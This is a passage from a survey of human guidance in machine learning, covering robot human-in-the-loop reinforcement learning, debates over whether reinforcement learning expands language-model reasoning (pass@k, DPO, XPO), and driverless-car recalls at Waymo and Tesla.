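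The robot's two thresholds depend on a budget set by the user. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of previously visited states exceed it. A robot in a dangerous kitchen would then ask roughly as often as one in a safe kitchen, though it would ask about its worst states first. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' *Catcher* agent showed that an agent with a good map of its blind spots can still go wrong if it asks too rarely.

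"Risk" here also means the risk of not finishing the task. A robot that fills the glass but scalds someone on the way would count as low-risk unless the definition of success excluded causing such harm.

### Corrections combined with reinforcement learning

In both of these methods, the robot learns by copying the person's recoveries. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses takeovers to help a robot learn from outcomes. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a network that detects success from camera images. The robot then practises, and a person takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover.

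The system stores the person's actions both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each store. The robot therefore keeps training on the person's actions, but it can abandon them if something else works better. The person steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, robots inserted memory cards, plugged in USB cables and assembled parts of a shelf with a 100% success rate. Policies cloned from the same amount of human data succeeded 29% of the time with the memory card and 26% with the USB cable. The robots that had practised were also nearly twice as fast on average.

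Besides the person, a low-level controller acted as a safeguard by limiting the robot's movements on tasks that involved contact. This matters when a robot is learning to push delicate parts into a circuit board. For the task of whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot's guidance came from 30 demonstrations recorded beforehand. The researchers used no takeovers on this task because correcting the robot mid-stroke would have been impractical.

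Frequent rescues can also make the robot overestimate how good its situation is. For this reason, Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, especially early on. If a person always catches the jug and finishes the pour, tilting too far leads to a full glass in the training data. The reward has no separate penalty for a near-accident, so it would not correct this overestimate.

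A person who prevents accidents during training may also leave the robot unprepared for changes in its surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that recent systems with this kind of human supervision do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes.

### Replacing the person with one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when people step in during HIL-SERL training and wrote rules to do it for them. Their system, AutoSERL, has a single demonstration, recorded at a safe distance from any obstacles. It uses three rules:

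- **Return to the path:** A window slides forward along the demonstrated path as the robot works. If the robot's hand is more than 2 centimetres from every point in the window, the system moves it to the nearest one, unless that point lies behind it.
- **Back up and replay:** Before training, a person marks a safe point on the path and a later point where the held object is in stable contact with its target. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps between these points, the system moves it back to the safe one and replays the demonstration up to the other.
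- **Stop helping:** Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches both other rules off. The researchers leave them on when the starting position varies.

The AutoSERL experiments covered six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer with a hook. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, depending on the task, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task without intervention. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no takeovers, trained for the same time, succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts on one task, 6 on another and none on the remaining four. AutoSERL reached 50 out of 50 at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five tasks. Hanging up the spoon took it 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL.

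The robot could still depart from the demonstration under the rules. In the plug task, it learned to finish in 54 steps, compared with the person's 99. In the drawer task, when the rules stayed on throughout training, performance rose and then fell, probably because the robot came to depend on them.

The rules also depend on each other. When the researchers removed the back-up rule and kept the first one, the robot did worse than with no intervention, because following the path sometimes led it to places where it got stuck.

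AutoSERL checks the robot's distance from an old path and whether the robot is making progress, but it cannot perceive danger directly. If somebody later puts a glass on that path, the distance rule could push the robot into it. This risk was largely untested, because the objects mostly stayed where they had been during the demonstration. In the one test with varied starting positions, the plug moved by up to 3 centimetres and the socket did not move. The training was also not fully automatic, because a person had to label each success by hand.

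### Constraints and recovery policies

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives harmful events a cost that is separate from the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit d. A common way to do this is to maximise

reward − λ × cost,

and to raise λ while the cost is above d.

Suppose the limit is one spill in 50 pours, and each spill subtracts λ from the robot's reward. A fast pour earns 1 but spills one time in five, while a slow pour earns 0.8 and never spills. With λ = 0.5, the fast pour is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the robot chooses it. The slow pour becomes better only when λ rises above 1. By then, the robot may have spilled many times, and the limit allows occasional spills even after training.

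Experiments therefore need to count violations during training as well as measure final performance. Rahtz and colleagues did both in the arena with the open edge. Their ordinary reinforcement learning agent lost a point for each fall and eventually collected all three apples, compared with an average of two for ReQueST. But even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. When the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10 points, training no longer converged. They used a fixed penalty rather than a full constrained method, and they point out that constrained methods usually need a program that recognises violations, which can be difficult to write.

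A *shield* prevents some of these violations by rejecting any action that breaks a rule set in advance, such as a limit on the jug's tilt, but it protects only against dangers its designers thought of.

A *learned recovery policy* takes over when the robot is in trouble and tries to return it to a safe state. It is a trained version of AutoSERL's second rule. According to Liu and colleagues, two other systems from 2026, FARL and UniIntervene, train such policies on many runs, which should help with a wider range of failures than a single demonstration can. But according to the UniIntervene paper, recovery can become much less reliable when a failure is outside the training data. For example, a robot that has learned to steady a wobbling glass may have no useful response to a broken one.

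### The safeguards side by side

| Method | What detects danger | What that judgement comes from | In an unfamiliar state | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human blocking | A person checking every action | The person's own knowledge | Depends on whether the person recognises the danger | Constant watching |
| Learned blocker | A neural network | The person's earlier decisions | May let a catastrophe through | 4.5 hours per game; about 110 days if attempts are rare |
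| ReQueST in the 3D arena | A reward model applied to imagined futures | Human exploration and scores for imagined clips | The imagined future may be wrong | 170 person-hours |
| HG-DAgger | A human driver | The driver's own knowledge | The driver has to notice and react quickly | Demonstrations, then constant watching |
| ThriftyDAgger | Disagreement between networks and estimated risk of failure | Human data and, for risk, the robot's own runs too | Asks for help if the networks disagree enough | 30 demonstrations in the ring task, then help on request |
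| HIL-SERL | A person watching the robot | The person's own knowledge | The person has to notice and react quickly | 20–30 demonstrations, then 1–2.5 hours of supervision |
| AutoSERL | Distance from a path and lack of progress | One demonstration and hand-set thresholds | Returns to the old path, even if it is no longer safe | One demonstration, two marked points and success labels |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | A cost function | Human rules or labels | May discover the danger by causing harm | Defining or labelling the costs |
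| Learned recovery policy | Usually a learned estimate of risk | Recorded failures and recoveries | Recovery becomes less reliable | Collecting the recordings |

The times come from very different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The measures of success differ too. Saunders and colleagues and Rahtz and colleagues counted catastrophes during training, but only in simulated worlds. The robot experiments mainly report how well the finished policies performed and how much help they needed, so they provide good evidence that takeovers speed up learning, but much less evidence of how many accidents the takeovers prevented.

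## Language models trained on human text and then by trial

A language model can practise far more than a robot, and with fewer safeguards, because a failed attempt at a maths problem breaks nothing and the next attempt can start at once. It also begins with far more human guidance, because it is first trained to predict text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about how much it gains from practice beyond what it learned from that text.

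### States, actions and guidance in text

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, treat the prompt and all the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The policy gives every possible next token a probability. After "Pour the water into the", it might give "glass" 60% and "piano" almost nothing. Writing a token changes the state in a completely predictable way, by adding that token to the text. An agent with tools faces more uncertainty, because its actions include web searches and commands, and their results become part of the state.

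Exploration mostly means *sampling*. The program draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different attempts. It seldom draws tokens with very low probability, so most attempts stay close to what the model would usually write.

Pretraining is behaviour cloning on a huge scale, with human text as the demonstrations. People then choose the prompts the model practises on, and often pick the better of two answers it gives.

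If a program can check the answer, engineers can skip the comparisons and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes the correct attempts more probable and the others less probable. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. As *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains, a model that never succeeds at a task therefore learns nothing from it.

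### Counting attempts with pass@k

A higher average score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the old ones more reliably. To distinguish the two, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

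Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A, so pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

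### The evidence that practice only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the original *base models* overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

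Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue's team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model was already likely to give the trained model's answers.

Part of the loss occurs because training makes a model's attempts more alike. Sampling more randomly from the trained model raised its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. Unlike training by trial, *distillation*, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, extended the range of problems solved. The distilled model's pass@k stayed clearly above its base model's as k grew. On this evidence, a language model trained further only by trial keeps the gaps left by its pretraining and develops a few new ones.

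Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration or several rounds of interaction with an environment might overcome this limit. Later studies have tried all three.

### Longer training, earlier training and tools

*ProRL* (2025) tested prolonged training. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), this training expanded the set of problems a model could solve, most where the starting model was weak. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training favours answers that already work, which can narrow a model's range, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration.

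*AuXSpec* found that reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems its model could solve. The model writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, it solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems only after training and one only before. The gap was narrowing as the number of attempts approached 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

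*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite for a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem, which is weak evidence for the paper's unqualified conclusion that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do.

The training just before reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on school maths problems. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 fell during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue's maths models had also skipped it. Also, 32 attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up with the model trained by reinforcement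 learning.

Tools change the problem more fundamentally, because an agent may need the result of one search before it knows what to search for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to look up the director first, and repeating that search won't help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate expert search sequences for 200 questions and had another version practise on the same questions. The table shows how many test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

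| Type of problem (100 each) | Base model | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the practised model solved five problems that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence that practice beat imitation is stronger, with a split of nine problems to one. The researchers had built the expert sequences from the known answers, so these examples presumably included no wasted searches to recover from, while practice would have included many.

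*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent that did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did in sixteen. The researchers had removed from the training set every prompt that the base model always or never solved, but the agent still learned to solve some that the base model never had. Sixteen attempts are few, though, and the base model might have solved some of those problems in a hundred.

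### Problems that a model never solves

Learning by trial is hardest when every attempt at a task fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that a common family of methods can't make progress if the model produces no correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a model needs some external structure before it can learn such tasks from rewards.

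Partial credit can help a model learn when it never fully succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers trained a model on a family of programming problems, none of which it had ever solved, by first rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. With this reward alone, the model soon stopped improving, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. When the researchers instead used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to an all-or-nothing reward, the model explored for a while before suddenly finding the key strategy, and its pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

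*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewarding each correct step. A small model's success at producing a particular film quotation rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, whereas training with an all-or-nothing reward failed. But rewarding each correct step requires someone to know what the correct steps are. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour the base model practically never showed, with people identifying some of the steps.

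In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of practice depends on what the model can already do, so the dispute has no single answer. If the model already produces some complete solutions, practice makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, practice can teach the combination, provided some attempts succeed. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first. An engineer can estimate which case applies by sampling many complete attempts and testing each skill separately.

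Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some could perform every component reliably but still failed to learn the combination, because they never produced a complete solution during practice. After a modest number of worked examples, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found gains at pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly, and only when the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

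As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add new combinations of a model's existing skills, so the claim that it *never* adds abilities looks too strong. But there is little evidence that a model can learn to do tasks far beyond its current abilities by practising without help.

### What pretraining leaves within reach

If practice depends on occasional successes, a pretrained model's average error in predicting the next token is a poor guide to what practice will achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure, the *coverage profile*:

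Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Here π is the distribution of answers in the training data, π̂ is the model, and y is an answer drawn from π for a prompt x. The profile is the share of answers that are at least N times rarer under the model than in the data, so lower is better. If an answer makes up 10% of the data for a prompt and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the ratio is 100. The answer counts as missed for N = 50 but not for N = 200, since people who sample more often can still find it.

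Chen and colleagues proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a program picks the best of N attempts. In a graph reasoning test, the profile also predicted pass@N better than a standard measure of average prediction error when N was large. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while average prediction error kept falling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards.

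The theory assumes that the training data contain good answers to the task. The profile can also fail to reveal a rare blind spot, because it weights answers by how common they are. If a model matches the data closely but gives zero probability to an answer that occurs once in a thousand, its profile is an excellent 0.001, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because that coefficient measures the worst ratio.

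### Old comparisons and fresh answers

For many tasks, no program can check the answers, so people compare them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a reward model learns to predict these comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, and training favours those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or new answers, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

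Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs a reference model that gives reasonable probability to every answer any candidate policy might produce. When training also uses fresh answers from the model, the reference model only has to cover policies that stay close to it.

A simplified version of their counterexample has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never gives C, so all the comparisons are between A and B. Suppose the comparisons imply that A should be twice as probable as B. A policy that gives A 67% and B 33% fits them perfectly. So does a policy that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97%, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between A and B. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the policy's implied scores for A and B are almost exactly right.

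If training used fresh answers, the second policy would produce C almost every time, and the enormous penalty for departing from the reference model would push it back. This protection works only if the reward model's scores are bounded, and it doesn't show whether C was a good answer. As with MILO, the method handles unfamiliar cases by avoiding them.

The fresh answers don't need ratings. Song and colleagues' *HyPO* trains on the old comparisons and uses fresh answers only to calculate the penalty. When summarising online posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO beat the reference summaries in 50.5% of GPT-4's judgements, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and drifted less from its starting point.

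Sampling new answers may still not produce a better one. Xie and colleagues consider a choice between two answers where the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. A version of DPO that repeatedly samples and compares its own answers may need exponentially more rounds as the penalty weakens. With a penalty weight of 0.01, their bound allows the method to fail for about 134,000 rounds.

Their remedy, *exploratory preference optimisation* or XPO, adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of answers typical of the reference model, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. If an ordinary answer keeps winning its comparisons, the rest of the loss raises its probability again, so the model isn't rewarded indefinitely for unusual answers. The number of comparisons XPO needs no longer depends on how well the reference model covers the best answer.

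An 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on one chat benchmark after three rounds of XPO, compared with 27.3% without the bonus. On another, it scored 27.2% with the bonus and 24.9% without it. Repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the practical benefit is unproven. XPO also relies on ratings of the answers that raters have seen least often. If raters misjudge an unusual answer, more exploration won't correct them.

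### Whether human data set a ceiling

That weakness is central to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that an agent can't discover a strategy its raters undervalue, because training will steer it away. For example, an expert who only reads a cake recipe may reject an odd ingredient that would have improved the cake. Someone who eats the cake also gives human feedback, but bases it on the result. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on results *grounded*, and want agents to learn mostly from them.

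Silver and Sutton make a similar case against human text, which can't contain a theorem nobody has found and which passes on shared mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and more text from the same period would have confirmed that explanation. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world. As a modern example, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Self-play in Go is a more extreme case because it needed no human games.

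AlphaProof supports part of this argument, because its human examples evidently didn't limit it to human methods. It generated about 1,000 proofs of its own for every human proof it started with, and Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

A medal is weaker evidence that an agent can go beyond what people know, since people win medals too and the olympiad's organisers already have the solutions. AlphaProof also doesn't show that an agent could do without human proofs, because it began with them. The medal doesn't settle the pass@k dispute either, because it doesn't show how many of the problems the system could have solved with enough attempts before reinforcement learning.

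### Tasks without a proof checker

Like Go, mathematics has a reliable test of success, and failed attempts do no harm. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however surprising. Most tasks lack these advantages. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from measurements such as resting heart rate. But 100 million trials of a twelve-week fitness plan would need more volunteers than the population of Germany. Resting heart rate can also improve without the person getting fitter, for example if they take beta blockers.

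Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward when they are dissatisfied. That would catch some of these problems, but it brings back human judgement, and users can't correct problems they don't notice. An agent could therefore surpass people at proving theorems and still share their blind spots about what makes a good treatment or a sensible business plan.

Office work falls in between. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, a simulated workplace where an agent acts as an intern. The agent has to attend meetings, audit transactions and plan advertising campaigns, but the instructions leave out essential clues, which it must find in files or by asking simulated colleagues. Its score is the share of checkpoints it passes on each task, averaged across tasks.

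On a selection of hard tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.24 alone and 0.83 with hints written by people. Several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. The hints supplied important parts of the strategy, so the comparison partly measures how much of the problem people had already solved for the model.

A separate test shows why experience helped so little. GPT-4o did similar tasks on two simulated days. After the first day, it received feedback and turned it into written advice for itself. Its score rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard tasks but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy ones. The advice covered the checkpoints the model had missed on the first day, but on the second day it often failed at different ones. The test measured note-taking and didn't change the model's parameters, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

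GPT-4o, a long-superseded model from 2024, scored 0.19 without hints on the benchmark's full set of hard tasks. The newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 without hints, so better models had already closed much of the gap. Fu and colleagues gave hints only to GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much a person could still improve a current model's performance.

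## Driverless cars in unusual road situations

A driverless car on a public road has one attempt at each situation, among people who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a language model that fails an audit in a simulated office can try again. The public record of what goes wrong after training is also unusually good for driverless cars, because companies in the United States have to report crashes and defects to regulators.

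### From recorded drivers to mixed training

In a typical driverless car, perception software turns the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and everything on it. A planner chooses where the car should be over the next few seconds, and a controller steers and brakes accordingly. The planner can learn from recordings of human drivers and from rewards it receives on simulated trips. Engineers also write rules for it, such as speed limits or a list of roads the car may not use.

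Two research papers from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, show how these ingredients came together. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on roughly 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene and predicted the car's next positions. Plain behaviour cloning was not enough. In simulation, the cloned policy got stuck behind a parked car, and after drifting off course on a bend it couldn't get back, a case of compounding error. The researchers made four changes:

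1. They hid the car's own recent motion in some of the examples, so that the network couldn't simply learn to repeat it.
2. They took recorded stretches of driving, moved the car a little off its path partway through, and drew a smooth path back.
3. They added penalties for hitting another road user or leaving the road. Some of the altered paths did one or the other, so the network could learn from collisions that no driver had had.
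4. They switched off the imitation loss for some examples, which left only the other losses to learn from.

The full version got past the parked car, recovered from the drift and drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. The mistakes invented for its training were small, like the random pushes that Zhang and colleagues added to robot demonstrations. Bansal's team also removed all freeway driving from the data because the drawing reached only 64 metres ahead of the car, which is too short at freeway speeds.

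Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, their policy maximises

expected reward in simulation + λ × average of log π(a|s) over the recorded human actions,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. In states that people never recorded, the policy has to learn from the reward, which discouraged collisions and leaving the road.

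The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped their test scenes by how likely a collision was. Cloning alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

The simulated trips still began from scenes that cars had recorded. The reward also covers only part of what makes driving acceptable. For example, a car loses no points for driving past a stopped school bus if it hits nothing and stays on the road. Engineers need another rule or reward for that case, or must rely on the human examples.

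### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo does not publish the mix of recordings, rewards and rules in its current cars, but its recalls give some idea of where that mix fails. Five recalls since December 2025 concern situations that drivers meet only occasionally. The first three vehicle counts in the table come from Waymo's reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the count for November.

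| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---:|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software, already installed |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | New software and better avoidance of planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
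| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | New software, already installed |

These counts measure how many cars ran the software. The number that misbehaved was far smaller.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then set off too early. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between late September and mid-November, and of no collisions.

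On this account, two reasonable aims conflicted, and a change elsewhere in the software made the cars favour the wrong one. The problem was not a state missing from the human data, since people wait behind school buses every day and the cars began by doing the right thing.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated its cars' software to stop them from illegally passing school buses. The company believed its cars now handled these buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, still reported five more incidents that November, though some may have involved cars waiting for the update. The district had documented 19 cases, including one where a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software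 after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In one, a car stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The error could have been the operator's, the software's or both.

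The later incidents may not share the original cause. In an earlier request to Waymo, NHTSA defined the behaviour it was investigating broadly enough to include passing a bus whose stop arm is only starting to move. A car arriving at that moment must handle a different situation from one already waiting.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem also continued after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of these seven cars, as saying it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

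Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are quite different faults, and Waymo doesn't separate them in the filing.

All 13 entries date from three days. The cars run much the same software, so a road layout that misleads one car can mislead the next one to arrive. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the software has, but it shows how one weakness can affect many cars before anyone intervenes.

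Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

Yet Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo changed its software again that day to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three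 more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to the federal filing cited in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A department spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars' repeated entries into closed lanes were an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were present. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

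A gap in the human data is a more plausible explanation here than with the school buses, at least for part of the problem. Drivers pass many closed lanes but rarely enter one, so recordings probably show plenty of closures from the next lane and very few from inside. A car that crossed the cones by mistake would have few examples of how to leave. That might help explain why some cars kept driving at speed once they were inside. It doesn't explain why they crossed the cones, because human drivers routinely demonstrate staying out of closed lanes.

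### Police officers and floodwater

The recall about officers directing traffic followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

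A human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer remembers the raised hand. A policy that relied only on the current view couldn't distinguish a junction where the officer was out of sight from one without an officer. The pouring robot in *FlowVLA* had a similar problem. Waymo's public account doesn't establish whether its software lost track of the officer or made some other mistake.

Hogan lists further complications of this kind in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may direct the car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Software that handles hand signals and freeway restrictions well separately may still lack a good response when they conflict.

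NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and any large collection of driving recordings contains many puddles. Recordings of cars entering deep water are probably scarce, because most drivers turn back. The driving policy may therefore have applied the same response to deep water, where it was dangerous. However, the filing gives no cause, and a badly set threshold for stopping would produce the same behavior.

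As a temporary fix, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Most new experience of driving on those roads in a flood then has to come from simulation, test tracks or cars with a human driver.

### Tesla's traffic violations

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving* (FSD) steers and brakes, but the version Tesla sells to drivers requires a person to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after linking FSD to 58 incidents in which cars had allegedly broken traffic laws. By 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) counted 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports that companies must file, though several of these 80 reports may describe the same incident.

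The alleged violations include driving through red lights, entering lanes for oncoming traffic, and going straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA is also examining whether FSD gives drivers enough warning to step in. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of the agency's process. In a letter to NHTSA published in June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal still described the agency's investigations into Tesla as ongoing (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

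Red lights and turn lanes are among the most common features of city driving recordings. If a driverless car fails at them in general, too few examples are unlikely to be the reason, although particular junctions can be confusing. The human examples could also have been bad.

### Whether the cars have picked up human habits

Cloning can pass on drivers' bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Most of the public evidence suggests that robotaxis have become pushier because of engineers' decisions, although people who notice the change sometimes attribute it to cloning.

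Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it considered necessary in busy San Francisco traffic. His remark describes a goal that Waymo could have reached with rewards or rules as well as with human examples. The origin of Tesla's rolling stops is clearer, because Tesla built them in as a feature. In early 2022, the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of FSD let them roll through some stop signs, as people also do, at up to 5.6 mph.

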